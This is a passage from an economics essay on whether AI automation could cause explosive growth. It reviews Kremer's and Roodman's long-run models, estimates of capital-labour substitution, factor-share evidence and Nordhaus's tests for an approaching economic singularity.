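| 3% (postwar automation rate, no drag) | 1.7% | 41 years |
| 4.5% (Moll and Imas's baseline) | 2.8% | 25 years |
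| 15% (Anthropic's extreme scenario) | 10% | 7 years |

The extreme scenario would need an even faster pace than this, because a falling labour share means that automation is growing faster than the capital it needs. The baseline of 4 to 5 per cent requires automation to proceed at more than 1.5 times its postwar pace, and the extreme scenario requires about six times that pace, starting within a few years. Changing the elasticity matters less. Even if σ were 0.5, firms would need to automate about 7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year for growth to reach 15 per cent.

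*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to economists' belief in weak links. That explanation holds for the long run, because permanent weak links would prevent an explosion. Over the next 15 years, growth estimates differ more because of the assumed pace of automation than because of the elasticity of substitution. AI developers know more than economists about what the next models will do, but less about how quickly hospitals, builders and schools will reorganise around them. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the industry extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy.

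Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford University and the National Bureau of Economic Research. According to the disclosure printed with his essay, the company first approached him after the essay was in proof. The essay and the March version of his work with Tonetti predate the job, but the Anthropic scenarios and the November working paper do not. Anthropic sells the technology whose effects the scenarios describe, and it gains if investors take very fast growth seriously. That is a reason to examine closely the pace of automation assumed in the extreme scenario, though two of the three scenarios are compatible with what Moll and Imas consider reasonable.

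## The case that steady growth is the exception

Jones and Tonetti's data begin in 1950, and the steady growth Kaldor described goes back only to the nineteenth century. Before that, growth was accelerating. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Some economists therefore think a theory of growth should explain the acceleration first and treat the last 150 years as a special case. In their theory, growth speeds up when all the important inputs increase with output. Population was one of those inputs until richer families began having fewer children, and machines that replace people could be another.

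### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer, whose O-ring theory inspired the idea of weak links, also wrote the best-known model of the long acceleration. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population rises until income per person falls back to subsistence. The second is that a larger population contains more inventors, whose ideas everyone can use.

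Let L be the population and let land, which is fixed, earn a share τ of income. Output is then

Y = Z L^(1−τ),

and income per person is Z L^(−τ). If income per person stays at subsistence, Z must rise in proportion to L^τ, so population grows 1/τ times as fast as ideas. With τ at one-third, a 1 per cent improvement in technology feeds 3 per cent more people. If each person is equally likely to invent something, ideas grow at the rate cL, where c is a constant, and therefore

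g_L = (c/τ) L.

Doubling the population doubles its growth rate. This relationship is the earlier equation for explosive ideas with φ equal to one and population in place of ideas, so population would become infinite at a finite date.

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population since 1 million BC. He found that annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. The table compares this relationship with some of his data.

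| Starting date | Population, millions | Actual growth, per cent a year | Growth by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Starting from the population of 1960, the rule gives an infinite population in 2023, when the actual population was about 8 billion. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had made a similar extrapolation in 1960, presumably as a joke, and got the date Friday 13 November 2026.

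A correlation between two rising series could have many causes, so Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with each other. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World. Larger regions had more people, so they should have progressed faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. The population of Flinders Island had died out. If technology had nothing to do with population, the four inhabited regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ending up in that order.

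The ranking of regions by population density supports the theory better than the densities themselves do. To reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer has to assume that people were about six times as inventive as his data on world population imply. Even then, his model predicts less than a sixth of the estimated density for the Americas. Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

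### World output since 10,000 BC

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, extended this work from population to world output. His series rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, based on 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. In his model, the growth rate rises with output raised to the power B, and random shocks such as plagues speed up or delay progress. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. Most of the data fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories the model generates. In the median projection from 2019, output becomes infinite in 2047.

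Roodman does not expect infinite output, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. The date is questionable even as a rough guide to timing, because the projection starts from the level of output and not its recent growth rate. Without the shocks, an explosion 28 years away would require growth of 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5 per cent, in 2019, but growth had averaged 3.7 per cent since 2000. Starting from that rate, with the same B, the explosion would come around 2069.

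In a companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman reports a harder test, in which he fitted the model only to data before a given date and then forecast the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and all four observations since 1990 were low relative to the forecasts. The model fits ten thousand years of data well on average, but it underpredicts output during the industrial revolution and overpredicts it during the recent period of steady growth.

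Roodman's theoretical argument does not depend on this fit. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation, ninefold in the second and 49-fold in the third. With constant technology, it would only double each generation.

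Roodman proves that when output feeds back into every input in this way, steady positive growth is in general impossible, and the economy either explodes or decays. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this result because it assumes that labour and technology grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. Uzawa's theorem also takes the growth rate of labour as given. If the number of workers rises with output, labour-augmenting progress has no steady path to preserve.

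### Why growth stopped accelerating

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) explains how such an economy could settle into steady growth. For most of history, more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output then raised incomes instead of population, which broke the loop. Capital still grew with output, but the returns to capital and ideas alone were too low to keep growth accelerating.

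The earlier condition for a loop between ideas and capital provides a check on this account. Let α now be the combined exponent of all inputs that grow with output, and suppose research effort grows in step with them. The strength of the loop is then (λ/β)/(1−α), and growth accelerates if this is above one.

| Period | Inputs that grow with output | α | Strength if λ/β = 1/3 | Strength if λ/β = 3/5 |
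|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1880, land earns a third of income | people, capital | 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Before 1880, land earns a tenth | people, capital | 0.9 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Since 1880 | capital | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| After full automation | capital, including AI | 0.95 | 6.7 | 12 |

The same model can therefore produce acceleration, then a period without it, and then an explosion, with only the list of inputs that grow with output changing. The first row is the weakest part. Kremer calls one-third a generous estimate of land's share, but if it was that high and λ/β was also one-third, population would have grown at a constant rate instead of accelerating. The theory works only if land's share was below one-third or returns to research were higher than Bloom and colleagues' modern estimate implies.

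The model can also generate the fall in birth rates itself. In the fuller version of Kremer's theory, population takes time to respond to higher income. As ideas improve faster, population growth cannot keep up, so income per person rises until families start having fewer children. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) uses one model to match thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a sudden rise.

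AI matters in this account because people could build more of it whenever output rose, just as they once had more children. Davidson asks whether this could make world output grow by more than 30 per cent a year before 2100, and finds it plausible but far from certain. He defines explosive growth by its rate, so constant growth of 35 per cent would meet his threshold without being an explosion of either type.

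Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same threshold and show that reaching it might not require new ideas. They estimate that hardware with the processing power of a human brain costs about $15,000. If software were as efficient as the brain and each such machine could replace an average American worker, saving 20 per cent of output would be enough for 30 per cent annual growth with no further technical progress.

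Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed arguments on both sides, including regulation and scarce energy, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". They made this forecast in 2023, before the AI progress of the past three years, and warned against placing much confidence in it.

### How much of the Kaldor facts the theory explains

For the period since 1880, the theory relies on semi-endogenous growth, which continues only if research effort keeps growing. In the earlier example, research effort grew by 4 per cent a year and output per person by 2 per cent. Suppose population growth contributes one of those four points and a rising share of workers in research contributes the other three. If one worker in a hundred does research at the start, every worker will be a researcher after about 155 years. Once the share stops rising, growth in output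 per person falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, and if population stops growing too, it falls towards zero.

Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) argue that permanent growth in these models depends in practice entirely on population growth, because it is hard to think of anything else that keeps increasing but that people cannot produce. Even in the high variant of the United Nations projection that Roodman cites, world population growth slows from 1 per cent a year to 0.7 per cent by 2100. Davidson thinks it about 75 per cent likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of the recent past, so he considers stagnation this century highly plausible if AI does not replace researchers. On this view, continued 2 per cent growth has the least theoretical support of the possible outcomes, although most forecasters treat it as the cautious assumption.

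The theory explains less well why growth was so steady while it lasted. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at a similar pace. For research effort to grow by 4 per cent a year throughout, the share of Americans doing research would have had to rise by about 1 per cent a year at first and by more than 3 per cent a year recently. Ideas cross borders, so American population is only a rough guide to the number of potential researchers. But nothing in the theory makes the share of researchers rise at the right speed to offset slower population growth.

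This argument also does not explain the stable labour share, because Kremer and Roodman both use Cobb-Douglas production functions, which hold factor shares constant by assumption. Labour's exponent falls from about two-thirds to zero between the third and fourth rows of the table, but nothing in the model produces that change. A complete theory would have to add a task model, such as Jones and Liu's, to explain why labour's share stayed roughly constant through two centuries of automation.

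### Weak data and one-off revolutions

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so the figures for it are estimates. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures both Kremer and Roodman use, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman had to fill most of the gaps in the income data before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population.

Errors in these figures cannot remove the acceleration. If a population of 4 million had grown by just 0.1 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would have reached almost 90 billion, so average growth must have been far below modern rates. Roodman also changed all his figures in proportion to their uncertainty, multiplying or dividing the oldest by about 2.7. The estimate of B moved only to 0.62 or 0.49, and the median date of the explosion to 2043 or 2050.

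The shape of the acceleration is much less certain, and the theory depends on it. According to Davidson, Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that growth may have risen in a single slow step around the industrial revolution, and that new ideas were not the main source of growth before it. This view probably also needs an earlier step for the invention of farming. If growth rose only in rare steps and did not tend to accelerate between them, a larger population did not cause faster growth in the way Kremer describes.

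Kremer's data give this objection some support. Population grew by 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.073 per cent from then until 1600. The growth rate roughly doubled, but Kremer's rule predicts a 13-fold rise, because the average population was about 13 times as large in the second period. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests account for some of the shortfall. Between 5000 and 4000 BC, population grew about 13 times as fast as the rule predicts, which is easier to explain by the spread of farming than by the number of inventors. Roodman's poor forecasts for the nineteenth century also suggest a break. Davidson weighs this evidence against the evidence from isolated regions and concludes that the feedback from population to ideas is probably an important but incomplete explanation.

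Accepting the step-change view would weaken the claim that acceleration is normal, but it would not show that 2 per cent growth is permanent. As Davidson argues, anyone who believes growth rose in steps has to explain why there will be no more of them. The case for an explosion after full automation would also stand, because it follows from models that economists built to describe the twentieth century. But accepting the step-change view would remove the evidence that such a feedback has already operated once.

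### The knife-edge dispute

In an AK economy with a fixed level of technology, capital's exponent is exactly one. If it were slightly lower, diminishing returns would eventually stop growth, and if it were slightly higher, output would become infinite in finite time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls the forecasts of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics". It argues that assuming AI can replace all labour removes labour from the equation, so the assumption already implies the explosion.

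The explosion depends mostly on the assumption that machines can replace all labour, and whether they can is an empirical question that no growth model can settle. But the explosion does not require capital's exponent to be exactly one. Erdil and Besiroglu show that when ideas also improve with investment, growth explodes if capital's exponent plus λ/β is above one. With λ/β at 0.32, any exponent above 0.68 is enough.

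The essay replies that λ/β would not stay at 0.32. If the number of AI researchers grew enormously, each additional one would contribute less and the ratio would drift towards zero. This is a better objection than the one about knife-edges. If natural resources earn 5 per cent of income, capital's exponent after full automation is 0.95, so the ratio would have to fall below 0.05, less than a sixth of its estimated value, to prevent a singularity. No one has evidence on research at that scale. Even if the ratio fell that far, growth could be very fast for decades, as in the earlier example of full automation with steadily improving ideas.

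The objection that a model relies on a knife-edge condition also applies to models of steady growth. In the simple equation for ideas, growth is constant only if φ is exactly zero. Semi-endogenous models allow any positive β, but they require population to grow at a constant rate forever, whatever its size. According to Davidson, Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of models can produce constant exponential growth only under a knife-edge condition.

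Some economists have looked for market forces that would keep growth steady. In a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, new firms keep entering and spread research more thinly, which offsets the increasing returns. But Davidson objects that the model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, and that a ban on new firms would make output infinite in finite time. Trammell found a similar flaw in other models in which new products dilute research.

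Growiec's result still does not show that growth is more likely to explode. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, extends the result to other exact patterns, so a path that follows Roodman's curve precisely would also need a special condition. Growiec adds that a tiny change in some parameter can always overturn a model's long-run predictions.

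The Kaldor facts do not require growth to be exactly constant for ever. In the simple equation for ideas, if growth starts at 2 per cent, any φ between about −0.08 and 0.07 keeps it between 1.6 and 2.5 per cent for 150 years. A φ of 0.07 eventually leads to a singularity, but only after about 700 years. The historical record is therefore consistent with a narrow range of φ, which includes values that lead to stagnation as well as values that lead to a singularity.

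## Are capital and labour complements? What the data show

A century of steady growth is consistent with either eventual stagnation or a singularity. Factor shares can narrow the possibilities because their response to new capital depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If σ is below one, labour still limits output, but if it is above one, sufficiently good machines could sustain growth by themselves.

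### Estimating the elasticity

Firms use more capital per worker when the wage w rises relative to the rental price of capital r. With the constant-elasticity production function, the relationship is

log(K/L) = constant + σ log(w/r) + (σ − 1) log(A_K/A_L).

If technology never changed, σ would be the percentage rise in capital per worker for each 1 per cent rise in w/r. But technology changes, and nobody can observe A_K and A_L directly. In the 1970s the economists Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez, and separately Sato, showed that data on inputs, output and prices are not enough to identify both σ and the direction of technical change.

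American figures in Young (2025), *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, show how serious the problem is. In the private sector from 1987 to 2021, capital per worker grew by 1.7 per cent a year, the wage relative to the rental price of capital by 0.9 per cent, and total factor productivity by 0.58 per cent. Labour's share of income averaged 59 per cent. The table gives the growth rates of A_K and A_L that these numbers imply for different values of σ.

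| σ between capital and labour | A_K, per cent a year | A_L, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | −1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1.25 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Every row fits the data equally well, so an economist who assumes that progress helps capital and labour equally will conclude that σ is 1.9, while one who accepts a falling A_K can conclude that it is 0.5.

Young points out that the productivity of capital (A_K) and of labour (A_L) can both have risen only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above 1.38, or above 1.72 for the years since 2004. Hardly any published estimates are that high. Both could have risen with a lower σ if official statistics understate productivity growth. But with σ at 0.5, true growth since 2004 would have to be 1.2 per cent a year instead of the measured 0.32, and Young considers so large an error implausible.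 A falling A_K is less strange in a task model, where automation spreads capital over more tasks.

Estimating σ therefore requires an extra assumption about technology. Young assumes that random shocks to the productivity of different inputs are unrelated. Using data on 61 industries, he estimates σ at around one-half (0.4 to 0.5 in Jones and Tonetti's summary of an earlier draft), with A_K falling and A_L rising. He calls his assumption heroic, so he also tries versions of the model that force σ above one. These fit the data less well, but in them the productivity of some inputs rises as that of others falls, as would happen if firms were moving tasks between inputs.

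### What three thousand estimates add up to

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022), the most thorough survey of the evidence, collects 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution from 121 studies. The mean estimate is 0.9 when each study has equal weight, which seems to support the usual Cobb-Douglas assumption of one.

Much of that support comes from publication bias. Imprecise studies should overestimate and underestimate the elasticity about equally often, but in this literature the less precise estimates tend to be higher, which suggests that researchers and journals discard low or insignificant results. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5 and a typical study has a standard error of 0.5. About one estimate in six will be negative, and leaving those out raises the average to 0.64. If journals print only estimates significantly above zero,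 the average rises to 1.25.

After correcting for this bias, Gechert and colleagues get a mean of 0.5. They reach 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6, by also favouring studies that compare industries instead of countries and studies that use firms' demand for capital as well as their demand for labour. They acknowledge that other economists may favour different studies. The 0.5 figure is safer because it depends only on the correction for publication bias.

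Averaging the studies' results cannot remove an error they all share, and a wrong assumption about technology could be one. Gechert and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that studies with different assumptions about technical change do not get systematically different results.

Other evidence gives a wider range of values for σ, mostly below one. According to Young, a separate survey of 2,419 estimates for the United States found a mean of 0.54 and a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) put σ at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other industrial countries. Their formula is an approximation that works well only when σ is close to one, so it is poorly suited to detecting a much lower value.

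An elasticity of 0.5 counts against several of the models that combine steady growth with an explosion. The Hanson-Sasaki model of robots assumes an elasticity of exactly one between equipment and labour, as does the calculation in which automated research and a capital exponent slightly above 0.4 are enough for a singularity. If σ is 0.5 instead, labour limits output in both cases until machines can replace it.

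### The elasticity between tasks is lower

All these estimates are of the elasticity between capital and labour, whereas the task models depend on the elasticity between tasks. The two elasticities differ because firms respond to higher wages both by using more of what machines already make and by automating tasks that people used to do.

Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the rental price of capital and the elasticity between tasks is 0.3. If firms automate no new tasks, capital per worker rises by about 3 per cent. If the higher wage also leads them to automate a few more tasks, capital per worker might rise by 5 per cent, and an economist would measure an elasticity of 0.5 between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the measured elasticity as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, and use this to defend their choice of 0.3.

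Automating a task can take years, so estimates based on short-run changes probably miss much of the second response. This matters for the theory that better machines kept growth steady. In the example based on Jones and Liu's model, the elasticity between tasks was 0.5, but capital and labour behaved in the long run as if their elasticity were one. Estimates of around 0.5 contradict that example if they already include all the automation that higher wages cause, but the example could still be right if they mainly capture the first few years.

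The elasticity can also change over time. In the model in *Putty-Clay Automation* (Martinez 2021), each firm must combine machines and working hours in a fixed proportion, so no firm can substitute one for the other. The economy as a whole still can, because higher wages drive the firms with the least automated machines out of business. The overall elasticity therefore depends on how widely automation varies between firms. A past estimate describes the technology of its time, so we can infer little from it about an economy in which machines can do every task.

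### The evidence for an elasticity above one

Two well-known accounts of rising inequality hold only if σ is above one. Thomas Piketty, in work with Gabriel Zucman and in his book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), inferred that it is because capital's share and the capital-output ratio rose together. If technology is unchanged and the ratio doubles from 3 to 6, a capital share of 30 per cent rises to 38 per cent when σ is 1.5, but falls to 15 per cent when σ is 0.5.

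In a passage quoted in *A production function with variable elasticity of substitution greater than one* (2021), Piketty and Zucman suggest that σ was well below one in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and later rose above one because advanced economies have more uses for capital. The same paper cites a 2000 study in which Duffy and Papageorgiou found σ above one in richer countries and below one in poorer ones. But Gechert and colleagues found that comparisons between countries give higher estimates.

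Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014) started from the price of capital goods instead of the quantity of capital. They attributed the worldwide fall in labour's share to firms replacing workers with machines as investment goods became cheaper. If the rental price of capital halves relative to the wage, capital's share rises from 35 to 39 per cent when σ is 1.25, but falls to 28 per cent when σ is 0.5. Their explanation therefore fails if capital and labour are complements. Gechert and colleagues report that Glover and Short traced the high estimate of σ to biases in the method and concluded that capital accumulation cannot explain the decline in labour's share.

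Both accounts infer σ from movements in capital's share, which works only if the direction of technical change is known. Automation can produce the same pattern even when tasks are complements. Piketty and Zucman also measure capital as wealth at market prices, so their ratio rises when land and houses become more expensive, even without new construction. Trammell and Korinek call the claim that capital and labour are substitutes controversial and side with the direct estimates. They add that if the two were already substitutes, growth should be accelerating.

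### Who gained what labour lost

By most measures, labour's share of American income has fallen substantially. Autor and Kausik report that it dropped from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. In Young's data for the private sector, it averaged 62 per cent between 1987 and 2004 and 57 per cent between 2004 and 2021. The official series that stood at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 covers different businesses and treats some kinds of income differently, so its level is not comparable with these figures.

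The size of the fall in labour's share depends on accounting choices such as how research is counted. Counting a firm's research as investment rather than as a running cost raises measured output, and the addition goes to capital. In an economy with an output of 100 and wages of 65, counting 5 units of research as investment raises output to 105 and lowers labour's share from 65 to 62 per cent, although no worker earns less. Martinez reverses this accounting change in his data and also leaves out finance and real estate.

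The fall may not be a general feature of advanced economies either. In the eleven other countries that Autor and Kausik studied, labour's share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021. Machines are available everywhere, so a purely technological explanation would have to account for why the United States was different. Autor and Kausik list globalisation, market power, weaker unions and demographic change as rival explanations.

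When labour's share of income falls, capital's share does not necessarily rise, because the rest of income also includes pure profit, which is what remains after a firm has paid for its workers and its capital. National accounts do not separate pure profit from the cost of using capital. Economists estimate that cost by multiplying the capital stock by the sum of the return investors require and the depreciation rate, and then treat the remaining income as profit.

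Suppose income is 100, wages are 60 and the capital stock is worth 300. If investors require a return of 11 per cent, capital costs 33 and profit is 7. If the required return falls to 9 per cent, capital costs 27 and profit is 13. Because interest rates fell for decades, studies that calculate profit this way, including work by Simcha Barkai, find that the shares of both labour and capital fell while the profit share rose. But if investors now want a larger reward for risk, the required return did not fall as far as interest rates, and some of the apparent profit is a payment for capital.

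### Benzell's puzzle

In his review of Aghion and colleagues, Benzell argues that a rising capital share is hard to reconcile with σ either below or above one. If σ is below one, capital's share should not be rising, especially when interest rates and growth are low. If σ is above one, the economy should be heading towards AK growth, which he also finds unlikely.

An elasticity above one leads to AK growth only if the return on capital stays high enough for people to keep saving, however much capital there is. Albrecht (2026) makes this point in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, against an essay in which Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but that AI will make him right about the future. Suppose the elasticity is 2 and people stop adding capital when its return, before depreciation, falls to 9 per cent. If the return would approach 6 per cent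 as capital grew without limit, accumulation stops when capital's share of income reaches two-thirds. Albrecht adds that fast progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so investors need a higher return to keep buying them.

A σ slightly above one is therefore compatible with a rising capital share and no growth explosion. The puzzle remains, because most direct estimates of σ are below one.

Benzell keeps σ below one and denies that capital's share rose. In work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Guillaume Saint-Jacques, he proposes that automation needs scarce inputs whose supply cannot expand. As machines become more plentiful, these inputs become more valuable, and statisticians record their earnings as profit. Physical capital's share of income falls, as it should when capital and labour are complements.

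Trammell also keeps σ below one but accepts that capital's share rose, and he credits the rise to automation, as in the task model.

Benzell's explanation implies that payments for machines have fallen as a share of income, while Trammell's implies that they have risen. The declining share paid to computers supports Benzell. So does the finding that labour productivity rose in more automated industries but capital's share did not, which Trammell himself cites in favour of Aghion and colleagues' model. The slowdown in growth after 2000 also counts against Trammell's explanation.

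Low interest rates are weaker evidence against Trammell's view than they seem. Benzell and co-authors calculated that ageing populations and large savings would have kept interest rates from rising even if automation had been five times as fast as in the past.

Benzell's explanation fits the period since 2000 better, if the estimates of pure profit are roughly right. Trammell's is more useful for Piketty's longer trend, which began well before the recent rise in profits. Both could be true, since automation might have raised capital's share over two centuries while most of the gains after 2000 went to scarce inputs. In either case, a rising capital share in the official data is not a reliable sign that capital has become a substitute for labour.

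### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) used economic data to test whether explosive growth was close. He defines a singularity as a point after which information technology makes growth rise rapidly, which is looser than the strict definition. In his model, technology improves at a given rate, so the explosion is of Type I.

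Growth in the model depends on whether information and other inputs are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, Baumol's cost disease limits growth. If they are substitutes, firms shift towards information capital as it gets cheaper, capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent, and growth accelerates.

Nordhaus derived six signs to look for. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators updated monthly, lists all six and follows three. The table combines its July 2026 readings with Young's figures and the estimates of σ above.

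| Sign | Data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour are substitutes | Estimates of σ | Mostly below one |
| Productivity growth rises | Output relative to inputs | Fell from 0.8 per cent a year in 1987–2004 to 0.3 in 2004–2021 |
| Capital's share of income rises | National accounts | Rising, on its earlier trend |
| Capital-output ratio rises faster and faster | Capital stock and output | Rose by 0.5 per cent a year before 2004 and 0.4 after |
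| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Stocks of computers and software | Computing equipment's share of all equipment is back at its level of the early 2000s |
| More productivity growth goes unrecorded | Special studies | No regular series |

Nordhaus found that productivity growth was slowing. Capital's share and information capital's share were rising, but so slowly that a singularity would be at least a century away. He concluded that a singularity was not near, which the forum post *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* takes to mean not before 2100. An earlier version of the paper had seven tests, including whether the price of capital goods was falling faster. Futurism reported that two of the seven pointed towards a singularity.

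More recent data on factor shares imply a similar date. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share of American business income rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023, so the ratio of capital income to labour income grew by about 1.7 per cent a year. At that rate, capital's share would reach 80 per cent around 2125, or later if part of the rise was profit. This extrapolation assumes that the trend will not change, but people who expect a growth explosion think it will.

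Trammell and Korinek report in the 2025 version of their survey that extending Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 does not change his conclusions. Capital and labour are still complements, growth is not rising, and other forces easily explain the modest increase in capital's share.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has replaced three of the tests. It considers σ and unrecorded productivity too hard to measure regularly, and it dropped the capital-output ratio because an explosion could raise or lower it. In the example economy, full automation tripled output from the same capital, so the ratio fell from 3 to 1. Under Nordhaus's fourth test, that fall would have been evidence against an explosion.

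Of the lab's 12 current indicators, six are neutral, four give mild evidence of a transformation and two give strong evidence. The lab sees no decisive evidence overall. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The lab calls evidence strong if the latest reading is above 95 per cent of the range of values that would be likely if the series' trend had stopped in 2010. A series that has kept rising slowly since then can pass this test without accelerating. Trammell is on the lab's team, so its verdict and his survey are not fully independent.

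### Which explosions would give a warning

These tests are best at detecting an explosion driven by capital accumulation, because factor shares can change well before growth does. In the Hanson-Sasaki example, labour's share of income fell by more than a third in 50 years, while growth rose by less than one percentage point.

The lab also estimates, for each industry, how much of a dollar spent on its product goes to the owners of capital throughout the supply chain. If this share reached 100 per cent for an industry that makes capital goods, capital could reproduce itself without workers. The share is flat or falling slightly for electronics, and the highest share for any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. Trammell and Korinek likewise find little evidence of explosive growth from this process in the supply chains for robots and computers.

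Nordhaus's six tests would give an early warning only if machines gradually became substitutes for people. In Aghion and colleagues' model, labour keeps most of the income until machines take over the last task, and Jones and Tonetti's three paths look the same for 75 years. A reassuring result on all six tests is therefore good evidence that capital is not yet driving growth on its own, but much weaker evidence about how close that point is.

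A growth explosion that began in research could come with even less warning, because machines could take over much of the work in AI laboratories without visibly changing national factor shares. The earliest sign would be in the laboratories' own spending. Trammell and Korinek report that capital's share of AI research costs is already growing substantially and at an increasing rate.

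## Will automation reach every task?

In the task model with complements, growth can stay steady while people still do one task in a hundred, but it jumps once machines take over those tasks too. Which outcome occurs depends on whether automation eventually reaches every task. A better estimate of σ would not show which to expect, because both outcomes are consistent with the same history and the same complementary tasks.

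### Rising wages and the cost of a robot

One argument that it will finish needs no forecast of better machines. It uses the Hanson-Sasaki production function, Z E^α (L + R/c)^(1−α), where E is equipment, R is robots and c is the capital needed to replace one worker. While all capital is equipment, one more unit of it adds αY/K to output and one more worker adds (1−α)Y/L. A firm that turns c units of equipment into a robot therefore gives up cαY/K and gains (1−α)Y/L. Robots pay once

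K/L > c · α/(1−α).

With α at one-third, firms start building robots when capital per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot. Capital per worker grows along with wages, so it eventually passes any fixed threshold. At 2 per cent growth, making the robot a thousand times as expensive delays the switch by only 345 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth with a collapsing labour share will probably come at some point, even if current data show no sign of it.

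The argument holds even if the elasticity is not one. On any balanced growth path with rising wages, the rental price of capital stays constant, so a robot with a fixed cost must eventually become cheaper than a worker. But wages must keep rising. Semi-endogenous theory predicts that growth will fade if the number of researchers stops growing, and capital per worker could then level off below the threshold.

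For automation to reach every task, the cost of replacing a person must also rise more slowly than wages. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of new tasks, it rises just as fast. People keep moving to newer tasks, where their advantage over machines is larger, so the amount of machinery needed to match one person in the newest task grows at the same rate as the wage.

### Whether new work can stay ahead of machines

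Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that new jobs only recombine small, unchanging operations that people already perform. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, preparing slides, forming speech and reading students' faces. A prompt engineer decides what result to aim for, writes an instruction, reads the output and judges whether to try again, and people did all of these things long before generative AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for AI that can do every task people can, could therefore do any new job as soon as it appeared. Korinek and Suh also analyse the case in which the difficulty of these operations has no upper limit, so that some always stay with people. But the brain has finite computing capacity, which suggests that there is a limit.

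Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, puts the brain at 10^16 to 10^18 computations a second and the economy's computers at about 10^21, enough to match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Using the lower estimate of 10^15 that Trammell and Korinek cite, the computers would match a million brains. This thousandfold range in the estimates matters less than it seems, because the stock of AI chips would grow by the same factor in about eight years at its recent rate.

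But computing capacity is not the same as ability, and people also have the advantage of learning from few examples. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, point out that nobody has data on a task that has just appeared, so people may do it better at first even if machines overtake them later. Suppose innovators replace 1 per cent of tasks each year. People always do 10 per cent of the work if machines need ten years to learn a new task, but less than 0.1 per cent if machines need a month. The finite-abilities argument therefore works only if machines come to match both what people can do and how fast they learn. The argument should extend to learning, since a finite brain does that too, but learning is the ability in which current AI systems are furthest from people.

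### How hard the hardest tasks are

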